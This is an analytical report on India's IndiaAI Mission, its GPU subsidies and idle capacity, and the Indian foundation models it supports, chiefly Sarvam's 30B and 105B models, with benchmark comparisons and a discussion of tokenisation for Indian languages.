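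The government may have left the foundation-model developers out of the total. Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* describes the hours as "sanctioned for research and development", which could be a narrower category. Or someone may have written "lakh" for "million". If the total is 93.18 million hours, the subsidy would come to ₹142 an hour, which is believable if the state pays the whole bill for the largest users. Sarvam's bill works out at about ₹138 an hour. The sanctioned hours would then cover 33 runs instead of 3.3. Either way, India has enough chips to repeat DeepSeek's 2024 training run.

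### The cost of the frontier

The most advanced models cost far more. *Modi's high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces reality check* (2026), a Bloomberg report in ThePrint, puts the cost of a single training run at $100 million to $1 billion, and that of the infrastructure behind such runs at hundreds of billions. At about ₹95 to the dollar, a $1 billion run would use up nine-tenths of the Mission's five-year budget. The $5 billion of short-term computing that weighed on Anthropic's third quarter was more than four times that budget.

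The fall of the rupee has widened the gap. The Mission's budget was worth about $1.25 billion when the cabinet approved it in March 2024, but Outlook Respawn's *India GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* converts it to $1.07 billion. Chip makers charge in dollars, so the same rupees now buy fewer GPUs. The Core reports that import duty also raises the price in India by 25–30%.

Sharad Sanghi, who runs the Indian AI cloud company Neysa, told Bloomberg that India could still build competitive systems with less money, as its space programme did when it reached Mars at a fraction of the Western cost. An Indian laboratory can hire engineers for less than an American one, but it pays at least as much for chips, which are the largest expense in training a frontier model, so the comparison works only for salaries.

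Private investors have not filled the gap. SoftBank, Prosus, Andreessen Horowitz and General Atlantic all turned Sarvam down in the months after the February 2026 summit, according to the same report. Accel withdrew near the end of the talks over doubts about Sarvam's late start and business model. Sarvam was raising about $300 million, with Nvidia among the investors. The full amount, with nothing set aside for salaries, would pay for three frontier runs at the bottom of Bloomberg's range.

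India has larger sources of public money than the Mission. Takshashila describes a Research, Development and Innovation Fund of ₹1 lakh crore over six years, almost ten times the Mission's budget, and AI is one of the fields it covers. But the fund mainly offers low-interest, long-term loans for technologies that are already fairly advanced. A developer with no reliable income would struggle to repay a loan for an experiment that failed, though the fund can also invest equity in start-ups. The fund has also started slowly, and the government cut its 2025–26 estimate for the fund from ₹20,000 crore to ₹3,000 crore.

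Officials want many more GPUs. *MeitY's Abhishek Singh* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that Abhishek Singh, a senior IT ministry official and the Mission's first chief executive, said in March 2026 that India might need up to 200,000. *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100,000* gives the cost of 1,000 GPUs as ₹5–8 billion (₹500–800 crore). At that price, 100,000 would cost ₹50,000–80,000 crore, or five to eight times the Mission's whole budget. These were statements of ambition, not an approved second phase of the Mission.

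### Why most of the chips stand idle

Much of India's existing computing power goes unused. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (March 2026) summarised an Economic Times report that users were running only a fifth of the Mission's GPUs. The figures, which veda.ng repeats, come from a letter the Mission's agency sent to the cloud companies. The companies had committed 33,099 GPUs. The agency had assigned 12,638 of these to users, who were running 7,418.

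About 25,700 GPUs were idle, and 80% of those had no user, so most of the problem arises before a team gets its chips. Officials may have been slow, few teams may have applied, or the chips may not have been in place yet.

Some of the chips arrived late. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reported in 2025 that companies had installed about 17,300 GPUs, while Jio Platforms and CtrlS had yet to deploy theirs. If the number had barely grown by the time of the agency's letter, users were running over 40% of the installed chips.

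Slow allocation is also part of the explanation. The Mission's biggest grant holder is BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. It won ₹988 crore, about half of the money for foundation models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that BharatGen was still waiting for GPUs to train a trillion-parameter model, a delay that a shortage of demand can't explain.

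BharatGen may have been waiting for the right kind of chip. A large training run needs thousands of powerful GPUs in one place with fast connections between them. By August the Mission's GPUs belonged to 15 companies with data centres in several cities, and a developer can't combine spare chips in Mumbai and Noida into one efficient machine. Subbarao told Singh that many of the chips suit inference (running finished models) better than frontier training. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India wants the government to concentrate its GPUs on a few strong teams. That would help with large runs but leave fewer GPUs for the universities that train future researchers.

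The rules also put off smaller users. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that a seven-day limit on leases creates "real operational risk" for start-ups adapting a model, because a job may not finish in time. Start-ups that sell at fixed prices also fear sudden increases in computing costs. Kate's figures suggest that demand is moving away from training new models. Over 60% of the start-ups asking for access want GPUs for inference, although training still uses about 80% of the hours.

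Other start-ups don't need the scheme. The Ken's *India has two sovereign-AI programmes. One is official, the other isn't* reports that many choose Microsoft, Amazon or Google because their investors' funding comes with credits for those clouds. An Indian H100 is cheap at ₹92 an hour, but the foreign clouds are free until the credits run out. By then, a start-up's software may depend on the foreign provider's databases and other services.

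Weak demand affects the wider market too. The Ken reports that use of E2E Networks' GPUs fell sharply in recent quarters. E2E also supplies the Mission, so its figures may partly reflect the same delays. BasisPoint Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* argues that companies buy computing when they see customers for it, and that chips bought in advance sit idle. It cites India's national supercomputing centres, where GPU use fell from around 60% in 2023 to about 57% in 2024. But 57% is still far higher than the Mission's 22%, so weak demand alone probably doesn't explain the Mission's low use.

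The Mission's chips are a small part of India's data-centre building boom. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, reports over $300 billion of investment commitments for Indian data centres in a year, nearly 300 times the Mission's budget. Rhodium expects capacity to at least triple within three years. A 20-year tax holiday and low construction costs attract foreign companies. Among major hubs, only Shanghai is cheaper to build in than Mumbai.

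Rhodium concludes that India is building computing power faster than it can use it, and that the new data centres will mainly serve customers abroad. If so, the boom will do little for Indian model developers, because an American cloud company that builds in Mumbai for customers in Singapore has no obligation to rent GPUs cheaply to developers such as Sarvam. Rhodium also expects local opposition to grow, because state governments gave land and power in return for jobs that data centres can't provide.

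Some of the planned capacity may never run at full strength. Data centres need electricity day and night, and in the second quarter of 2026 India wasted 11% of its solar power because the grid could not carry it.

Rhodium thought Chinese developers, who are short of chips, would want to rent India's spare capacity while American rules on remote access had gaps. Three weeks later, the November rule on remote access required American licences for large deals of this kind, so Indian owners of idle GPUs may have lost a big group of potential customers.

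### What stays foreign in an Indian model

An Indian model still depends on American hardware. Nvidia, which owns part of Sarvam, says Sarvam trained its models on more than 4,096 H100s, using Nvidia's networking equipment to connect them and its Megatron-LM software to divide the work. The government accepts that it has little choice of supplier, saying in a parliamentary answer that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", as reported in News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026).

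Switching to another chip maker would take work as well as money. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for its own chips, and would have to adapt and retest them for a rival's. The Mission's 2025 price list includes chips from AMD, Intel and Amazon, but those companies are also American, so their chips would not protect India from an American export order.

India's reliance on foreign clouds is a more immediate weakness. In 2025 Microsoft blocked Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner with Russian backers, from its own data on Microsoft's servers, citing sanctions. The standoff lasted a week. In one way this supports Bernstein's warning better than the June order to Anthropic does, because Microsoft singled out one Indian company. Foreign clouds host about a third of Indian government systems, according to a person who spoke to Bloomberg. They include DigiLocker,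 which stores citizens' identity documents, and DigiYatra, which checks passengers' faces at airports. Both run on Amazon's cloud, and an Indian language model would not restore them if Amazon cut them off.

The government is building some capacity of its own. It has ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion operations a second) for a state data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the system would match about 1,100 H100s and take three and a half months to do a training run like V3's. PIB also describes plans for a secure national cluster of 3,000 GPUs. These machines would keep working during a dispute with a cloud provider, though India would still have to import replacements.

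Sridhar Vembu, a co-founder of the Indian software company Zoho, therefore wants India to develop the whole technology stack, from chips to software, and not only a model. Sarvam's reliance on Nvidia and DigiLocker's reliance on Amazon show why. Replacing foreign clouds is more urgent than replacing foreign chips, because a cloud provider can lock a customer out in a day, whereas the GPUs already in Indian data centres would keep running for years after an embargo. Clouds are also easier to replace. The Core sees no near-term substitute for Nvidia's chips, but thinks Indian companies could build the databases, login systems and similar services that start-ups now rent from American suppliers. It suggests that government purchasing could guarantee these companies their first customers.

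G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, and the American chip maker Cerebras plan to build a supercomputer in India. It would give Indian researchers an alternative to Nvidia, but Cerebras has to follow the same American export rules as Nvidia, and the project would also make India partly dependent on G42.

Engineers at IIT Madras are working on an Indian 7-nanometre processor, but Bloomberg does not expect it before 2028. Nvidia used a 7-nanometre process in 2020 for the A100, the GPU that High-Flyer bought for its early research, so the Indian chip would arrive at least eight years later.

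The government is spending much more on chip factories than on AI. On 15 July 2026 the cabinet approved ₹1.27 lakh crore for the second phase of its semiconductor programme, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026). That is about 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget, and it follows ₹76,000 crore for the first phase. By August the government had approved 12 projects, and three had begun commercial production. The programme aims to meet 75% of India's demand for chips by 2030, according to *₹1.25 Lakh Crore Outlay for India Semiconductor Mission 2.0* (2026). India could reach that target with chips for cars, phones and household appliances and still import every GPU it uses to train AI models.

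## The foundation models India has built

Sarvam AI trained two language models on the IndiaAI Mission's imported GPUs and announced them on 18 February 2026, four months before Bernstein's report. They were then the largest models that any Indian organisation had trained from scratch. Sarvam named them 30B and 105B after their approximate sizes in billions of parameters. It released both under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may download, change and sell them.

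### How Sarvam built its models

Both models use a mixture-of-experts design. The larger model's router picks eight of 128 experts for each token, and one more expert processes every token, according to Sarvam AI's model card, *Sarvam-105B*. The 105B model therefore uses only 10.3 billion parameters for each token, and the 30B model uses 2.4 billion.

Sarvam's models use two methods that DeepSeek had already published. Like DeepSeek-V3, they balance the load across their experts by adjusting a number attached to each one, and the 105B model also keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens.

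Sarvam AI trained its 105B model on 12 trillion tokens and its 30B model on 16 trillion, according to the company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. The data included web pages, code, mathematics, specialised material and a good deal of synthetic text. Sarvam devoted a "substantial portion" of the training to the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, but has not published the percentage.

Pre-training took about 7.4 × 10²³ operations for the 105B model and 2.3 × 10²³ for the 30B, by the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token. Together that is about 30% of what DeepSeek used for V3. If Sarvam's chips had run as fast as DeepSeek's, the two runs would have taken about eight days on the 4,096 H100s that the Mission assigned to Sarvam for six months. Sarvam was probably less efficient, but even at a third of that speed the runs would have taken under a month, leaving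 most of the six months for experiments and post-training.

In post-training, Sarvam first trained the models on good answers and records of successful tool use, then applied reinforcement learning. As with DeepSeek's R1, a program scored many attempts at each problem. To save computing, Sarvam's software gave more attempts to problems that the model solved only some of the time. If a model solves a problem in all of eight attempts, or in none, it has no better and worse attempts to learn from.

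### What "trained from scratch" means

Sarvam had good reason to stress that it trained these models from scratch. In mid-2025 it had released Sarvam-M, a post-trained version of the French model Mistral Small. Rajagopalan (2026), in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*, recalls that the release drew sharp criticism and extensive online ridicule because the government had chosen Sarvam to build a sovereign model. Sarvam had disclosed the method in its own account of Sarvam-M, which describes post-training "an open pre-trained model".

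That criticism does not apply to the 30B and 105B models. "From scratch" means that Sarvam did the pre-training itself, without starting from anyone else's parameters. Outside sources also describe the models this way, including the testing company Artificial Analysis and *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a small Tamil model. Sarvam had also trained an earlier model from scratch, Sarvam-1, which has about two billion parameters.

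Pratyush Kumar, who founded Sarvam with Vivek Raghavan, went further at the launch, saying "Everything that Sarvam has built is from scratch, with no data dependency," according to Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026). "No data dependency" is too strong, because Sarvam took prompts for post-training from open datasets and used other developers' open models to remove problems that were too easy or too hard. In its account of the training, Sarvam also does not name the models that generated the synthetic text, so some of the 105B model's abilities may have come indirectly from foreign models.

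Even so, Sarvam can repeat the pre-training with more Marathi or more medical text, and it needs nobody's permission as long as its chips keep working. The Pune hospital's supplier could not repeat the pre-training of a DeepSeek model it had downloaded.

### Two sets of test results

Sarvam compared the 105B model with three open-weight models of similar size: Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. These are some of the results, in percentages.

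| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU Pro) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 25) | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| Short programming problems (LiveCodeBench v6) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| Customer service with tools (Tau2) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 34.5 or 60.9 |

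Sarvam published two scores for Qwen3-Next on the software test, 34.5 in its announcement and 60.9 on the model card. With the higher score, Sarvam's model comes last of the four.

Sarvam reported that its 105B model scored higher than GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of the 14 tests in its announcement. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), an independent evaluation published in April, ranked GLM-4.5-Air higher overall. On an index combining Artificial Analysis' own set of tests, the 105B model scored 18, GLM-4.5-Air 23 and gpt-oss-120B 33. The 30B model scored 12, compared with 22 for Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and 30 for Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash.

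Two of the index's tests show weaknesses that Sarvam's selection of tests mostly misses. In a test of difficult programming work at the command line, the 105B model completed 1.5% of tasks, while GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5%. In a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance, the 105B model scored −60 and the 30B −72, because both usually guessed when they did not know. A hospital could not safely let such a model answer questions about medicines unless the application supplied the facts.

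The 105B model did better at agentic work, where Artificial Analysis gave it 25 points, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air's 21. Both Sarvam models also improved greatly on Sarvam-M, which had scored 8 on the main index.

Sarvam also compared the 105B model with larger models, but chose ones from the first half of 2025, including DeepSeek's May update of R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Sarvam's model did far better than all of them at finding information on the web and came last at repairing software. Sarvam's own evidence therefore suggests that its model was roughly level with systems that were not the best of their time and were nine months old when it appeared.

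### Testing Indian languages

Sarvam made its own test for Indian languages. Its researchers wrote 110 prompts in English, 50 of them general conversation and 20 each on science, mathematics and coding. They translated each into the 22 official languages, in both the native script and the Latin letters that many Indians use in messages. They then used Google's Gemini 3 to compare pairs of answers from different models on fluency, correct use of the language, usefulness and length. They gave it English reference answers generated by Claude Opus 4 to help it assess usefulness.

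Sarvam's 105B model won 90% of comparisons and its 30B model won 89%. Gemini was the judge, which made it harder for Sarvam to favour itself, although Gemini may be a poor judge of smaller languages such as Santali. The prompts were translated from English, so they leave out questions that only an Indian user would ask, such as one about the mushroom that Ho speakers call "gein".

Sarvam AI's product page, *Sarvam-105B*, lists only English and the ten largest Indian languages as supported, so the company seems less sure about the other twelve.

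Sarvam's more specialised models have a better claim to lead the world. Rajagopalan reports that Sarvam Vision, a three-billion-parameter model that reads scanned documents, scored 84.3% on one standard test, compared with 82.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 69.8% for GPT-5.2. Sarvam's speech recogniser got 19.3% of words wrong on a test of the ten most spoken Indian languages, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro or OpenAI's transcription model. Such models could digitise the regional newspapers and radio archives that Indian developers need as training data.

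### The November upgrade

On 22 November Sarvam released a new version of the larger model, Sarvam-105B-1711. In the company's tests of conversational agents, the average score rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and the score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*. The older version's 30.1 is surprising because it had won 90% of comparisons in Indian languages nine months earlier. The two tests measure different things, but the contrast shows that a high score on a company's own test is weak evidence of how well a model will perform elsewhere.

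Kanchwala reports in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 74.0 on the same set of tests, about level with Sarvam's model, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 66.3. Both are cheap, fast models for routine work, well below each company's best. Artificial Analysis has not published a score for Sarvam on the current version of its index, so the upgrade's effect on the weaknesses found in April is unknown.

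The upgraded model costs ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens, an introductory price that lasts until the end of 2026. A post on X that Kanchwala quotes converts the ₹25 to $0.15, but at ₹95 to the dollar it is $0.26. The $0.15 is probably an average across input and output, since a mix of three input tokens to one output token would cost ₹13.75 per million, or about $0.14. The same post gives $0.85 for Flash-Lite. At Sarvam's prices, the Pune chatbot's 20 million input and 5 million output tokens would cost ₹325 a day, or about $3.40. The same usage would have cost about $6 a day with the cheapest DeepSeek model in the July figures.

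The hospital could also run the model on its own hardware to avoid paying by the token and keep patients' questions inside the building. Sarvam offers a compressed 65-gigabyte copy that runs on a single Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory.

### A trillion parameters by January

In June 2026 Sarvam raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. HCLTech, one of India's large IT services companies, contributed $150 million and agreed to develop language models with Sarvam for its global clients, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). Bernstein's account of cautious services companies would not predict such an investment, though HCLTech made it three years after Sarvam was founded and had a product for its clients in mind.

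Nvidia later added $75 million. Dhruvaraj (2026) puts Sarvam's total funding since 2023 at about $349 million in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* The data company Tracxn counts the rounds differently and reaches $345 million for 2026 alone. Avik Das (2026) reports in *Sarvam Leads Indic AI Funding with $345 Million in 2026, Tracxn Reveals* that, by Tracxn's count, Sarvam received 87% of the $399 million that investors put into Indian-language AI companies that year, leaving $54 million for all the others. DeepSeek's latest funding round was nearly 40 times the $399 million total.

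Sarvam announced on 30 July that it was building a model with more than a trillion parameters, which it expected to finish within six months. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that Kumar said it would compete in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research. Sarvam had not released the model by early December, but the six months run until the end of January 2027. In November Kumar said that more new models would follow within two weeks, but did not say that the trillion-parameter model would be one of them.

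Sarvam appears to have enough chips. Dhruvaraj reports that it has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, and wants 10,000. If the model uses one parameter in 18 for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 does, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 5 × 10²⁴ operations. If each Blackwell chip is twice as fast as DeepSeek's H800s, 2,000 of them would finish in about six weeks.

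Artificial Analysis found that Sarvam's 105B model performs worse than others of the same size, which suggests that Sarvam has more to gain from better data and post-training than from more parameters. Coding and cybersecurity, the first two uses on Kumar's list, are also where American and Chinese developers compete hardest.

### The Mission's other models

The Mission had received 506 proposals for foundation models by the end of April 2025. By July 2026 the government had chosen 20 to support, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones, according to NewKerala's *India Identifies 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Most of the best-known teams planned much larger models than they have released so far.

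*IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* describes Sarvam's original commitment to build an open 120-billion-parameter model for public services. Rediff's *India Selects 3 AI Teams for Foundation Models* describes the plans of the three companies chosen next. Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* describes BharatGen's plans.

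| Developer | Parameters planned in 2025 | Largest model released by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | 120 billion | 105 billion |
| BharatGen | Up to 1 trillion | 17 billion |
| Soket AI | 120 billion | EKA-1, size not announced |
| Gan AI, apparently now Chariot | 70 billion | 10.7 billion |
| Gnani AI | 14 billion, for speech | Speech-to-speech model, size not announced |

A smaller model is cheaper to run and may suit its purpose better. But Gan AI had aimed to surpass the global leader with a 70-billion-parameter model, and an 11-billion-parameter model is unlikely to do that.

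**BharatGen**, the Mission's biggest grant holder, builds general models for the whole country. The government's Department of Science and Technology says in *Launch of BharatGen* that the project aims to produce text and other content in many Indian languages. BharatGen's first language model, Param-1, had 2.9 billion parameters and was trained on Hindi and English. Param2 covers English and all 22 official Indian languages, and can call other software, such as an appointment book. *Agaram 2.5B* reports that Param2 has 17 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion of them for each token, as many as Sarvam's 30B uses. In June, BharatGen was still waiting for GPUs for the trillion-parameter model.

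**Gnani AI** makes models for telephone calls. The government describes Gnani's Mission project as a speech-to-speech model, which takes in speech and produces speech. An ordinary voice assistant turns the caller's words into text, sends the text to a language model and reads out the reply. Each stage adds a delay, and the text loses the caller's tone. Gnani has trained its speech recognition on ten years of recordings from Indian call centres, which gives it data that foreign developers lack. The minister's July answer to parliament lists the model among those the Mission supports, but gives no test results.

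**Soket AI** released EKA-1 in early November 2026. IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) describes it as an open model for mathematics, code, reasoning and agentic work in English and the 22 official languages. Soket's chief executive said EKA-1 suited banking, financial services and cybersecurity in India, while the original plan named defence, health care and education. The announcement gives no parameter count or test results, so a bank would have to compare EKA-1 with Sarvam's or DeepSeek's models itself before choosing it.

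**ZenteiQ** released Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B at the same time, for use where connections are poor or data is sensitive. They answer questions from documents the user supplies, and can run on a phone without the internet. A soldier or a factory engineer could search a repair manual without a signal. If ZenteiQ compresses each parameter to half a byte, the 2B model needs about 1 gigabyte of memory and the 5B model about 2.5. IANS gives no test results for these models either. They have too few parameters to hold much general knowledge, but they need less of it when they are given documents.

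**Chariot** released Chariot-1 on 26 November. It includes a language model in three sizes, with 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters, and a model that reads text aloud in English and ten Indian languages. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the largest language model uses four billion parameters for each token. Sarvam and BharatGen had both trained models from scratch earlier, so the title is wrong to call Chariot's models India's first.

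Chariot almost certainly took Gan AI's place. The ministry counts Chariot among the first four teams the Mission selected, but the Press Information Bureau lists those four as Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI. Sarvam, Soket and Gnani still use those names. Faisal reports that Chariot's founders set it up in 2026, so it may be a new company rather than Gan AI renamed.

### Why Hindi costs more than English

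Chariot's main technical claim concerns tokens, which are harder to use efficiently in Indian languages than in English. A developer usually builds a tokeniser, the part that splits text into tokens, by running a program over a large sample of writing. The program starts with very small pieces and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often, until the vocabulary is full. If most of the sample is English, common English words become single tokens while Hindi words stay split into pieces.

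The table shows how two simplified tokenisers split the instruction "खाने के बाद दवा लें" ("take the medicine after eating"), with the number of tokens each produces. The first has only single Hindi characters in its vocabulary, including vowel signs. The second was trained on enough Hindi to learn whole words, and it joins each space to the word after it.

| Tokeniser | खाने | के | बाद | दवा | लें | Spaces | Total |
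|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 19 |
| Whole words | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Most real tokenisers fall between the two. In the worst case, a tokeniser has no Hindi characters in its vocabulary and has to use bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte and a Hindi character takes three, so this sentence would need 49 tokens.

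At the same price per token, the hospital would pay almost four times as much for 19 tokens as for five. The patient would also wait longer, because the model produces its answer one token at a time. A model that can read 128,000 tokens at once could take in 128,000 such words with the second tokeniser but only about 34,000 with the first.

Developers measure the problem as fertility, the average number of tokens per word, which is 3.8 for the first tokeniser in the table and 1 for the second. Sarvam designed its tokeniser for 22 languages in 12 scripts and found that it needed fewer tokens than other open ones, especially for Odia, Santali and Manipuri. This saving adds to the gains from faster software. Sarvam AI says that on an H100, its 30B model produces three to six times as many tokens per second as a comparable Qwen3 model, and up to ten times as much Indian-language text when the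 tokeniser's saving is included.

### Chariot's shared alphabet

Chariot uses a method called IndicShift to represent many scripts with one alphabet. Most Indian scripts descend from the ancient Brahmi script and have matching letters. The sound "ka", for example, is क in Hindi, ক in Bengali and క in Telugu. An ordinary tokeniser treats these as unrelated symbols. IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts to 350 shared letters, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

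The word for "name", for example, is नाम in Hindi, নাম in Bengali and નામ in Gujarati, and the three spellings match letter for letter. In a shared alphabet, the word takes up one place in the tokeniser's vocabulary instead of three, which leaves two for other words. The single spelling also appears more often in the training data, so what the model learns from Hindi text can help it with Bengali and Gujarati. The software has to convert each answer back into the right script before showing it to the user.

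The smaller alphabet saves tokens by letting longer pieces of text fit into the vocabulary. It does not shorten the text itself, since "नाम" still has three letters after the conversion. Chariot reports up to 2.5 times fewer tokens on Indian text than OpenAI's GPT tokeniser, so a passage of 1,000 tokens would shrink to 400 at best. IANS does not specify which OpenAI tokeniser Chariot used for comparison, and the newer ones handle Indian languages much better.

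Chariot also reports that models with IndicShift performed 5% to 8% better in Indian languages after the same amount of computing, with no loss in English or code. This is useful for India, which is short of both text and chips. The gain will probably be largest for languages that share many words, such as Hindi and Gujarati, and smaller for Tamil, which has more vocabulary of its own. Because Chariot has made IndicShift open source, Sarvam and BharatGen could use it in their next models.

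Another Chariot method, nested training, produces the three sizes of Chariot-1 together. The name suggests that each smaller model consists of some of the larger one's parameters, as in similar methods elsewhere. Chariot reports a 62% improvement in training speed over training the three separately, which is close to a simple estimate. Training work is proportional to active parameters, which total about 6.4 billion for three separate models (4 + 1.7 + 0.745). If the smaller two required no extra work, Chariot would train only the 4 billion of the largest, about 61% faster.

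This lowers the cost of producing a family of models but does not improve the largest one. The ministry's announcement contains no scores for Chariot-1 on general tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding. The company has made a stronger claim about speech, reporting in October that its new recogniser, which transcribes the ten most spoken Indian languages as people talk, made fewer errors than every rival it tested, including Google's, according to Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026).

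### Who uses the Indian models

Sarvam has the clearest evidence of use. In July it reported handling more than two million conversations and ten million requests from other software every day. Its technology provides voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system. The insurer SBI Life is introducing Sarvam's conversation service for 80 million customers and 350,000 distributors. Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam's document systems have digitised over 35 million pages and that its speech models transcribe more than 500,000 hours of audio a month.

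Much of this work involves speech and documents, where Sarvam's models do best. The 30B model runs the conversation service, and the 105B model runs Sarvam's assistant, Indus. The 105B model is also the basis for Sarvam's Prism, which makes simple decisions in 44 milliseconds, according to Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*.

Sarvam's revenue rose from ₹1.5 crore in the 2024–25 financial year to ₹45.1 crore in 2025–26. Between April and June 2026 alone, Indian users spent ₹62.2 crore on the Claude app and ₹112.8 crore on ChatGPT. By May, ChatGPT had 330 million monthly users in India, Gemini had 229 million and Claude had 72 million. The comparison is a little unfair because Sarvam sells mainly to businesses and governments, but it shows which models Indians have got used to.

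Developers have shown moderate interest in the 105B model. It had 19,440 downloads in one month in the spring of 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A download can be for anything from a student's experiment to a bank's new system, so the number is a poor measure of how much the model is used.

Sarvam's catalogue is the best clue to what Indian companies want. On 16 November it launched Token Factory, which rents out models running on GPUs in India. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that six of the eight models were Chinese, including DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and only one was Sarvam's. Sarvam evidently expected customers to want Chinese models, even though it was founded to give India its own.

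Critics accused Sarvam of abandoning its purpose and of using public money to host Chinese models. Kumar replied that Sarvam had obtained these GPUs privately, and that the Mission's subsidy had gone to cloud companies, as it did for every start-up. He said many Indian businesses need fast answers and data that stays in the country, whichever model they choose. Bordoloi defends the service as a way to pay for research until Sarvam can build better models. That is reasonable, since Sarvam has no hedge fund to finance it, as DeepSeek did. But the service also makes it easy for Indian customers to avoid Sarvam's own model.

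### Is any of them globally competitive?

Bernstein was right in June 2026 that India had no general-purpose model to match the best American or Chinese ones, and that was still true in early December. Sarvam's 105B model trailed even open-weight models of its own size in Artificial Analysis's tests. It was especially weak at programming, the work that matters most to India's IT exporters. If every foreign developer cut India off, a company in Bengaluru would write better software with the last DeepSeek model it had downloaded than with Sarvam's model.

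In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an audience in New Delhi that it was "totally hopeless" for an Indian start-up with $10 million to compete with OpenAI at training foundation models. Sarvam's models don't compete with OpenAI's best, even though its computing award alone was worth about $26 million. But they show that an Indian team can carry out every stage of training, which nobody had shown at this scale when Altman spoke. That ability would matter most if China stopped publishing its models, because India could then train its own successors to them, though it would start from a lower level of capability.

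The claim is much weaker for speech and documents in Indian languages, where Sarvam and Chariot report better results than Google or OpenAI, and Sarvam has customers on a national scale. Bernstein recommended starting with these narrower models, and Sarvam was selling several of them before the report came out.

Foreign developers may soon compete in this market. Nvidia has been adding Indian languages to its open Nemotron models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes extra pre-training of one model with different shares of Indian-language text. The average score on four tests rose from 63.1 with a 10% share to 65.6 with a 30% share. Nvidia plans to publish the synthetic text and the software that produced it. Indian developers could then train on that text, but so could Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

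## Other ways to reduce dependence

In June 2026 Bernstein proposed a remedy narrower than its call for Indian foundation models. Business Today summed up its report as a call for an Indian DeepSeek, and the news agency IANS quotes its warning against building India's AI future on "borrowed models". But the remedy that IANS and Das describe is domain-specific models trained on proprietary data, in fields such as health care. The cheapest way to build such a model is to adapt one borrowed from another developer.

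### Two ways to make a specialist model

A developer can train a domain-specific model from scratch or post-train an existing model. Training from scratch is hard because domain-specific text is scarce. Suppose a group of hospitals owns a million discharge notes of 1,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in all. Sarvam pre-trained its 105B model on 12 trillion. A model trained only on the notes would learn doctors' abbreviations but not enough ordinary language to talk to a patient. The developer would have to add trillions of tokens of general text, which would mean training a general model with some extra medical text. Bernstein says India lacks the ability to train such a general model.

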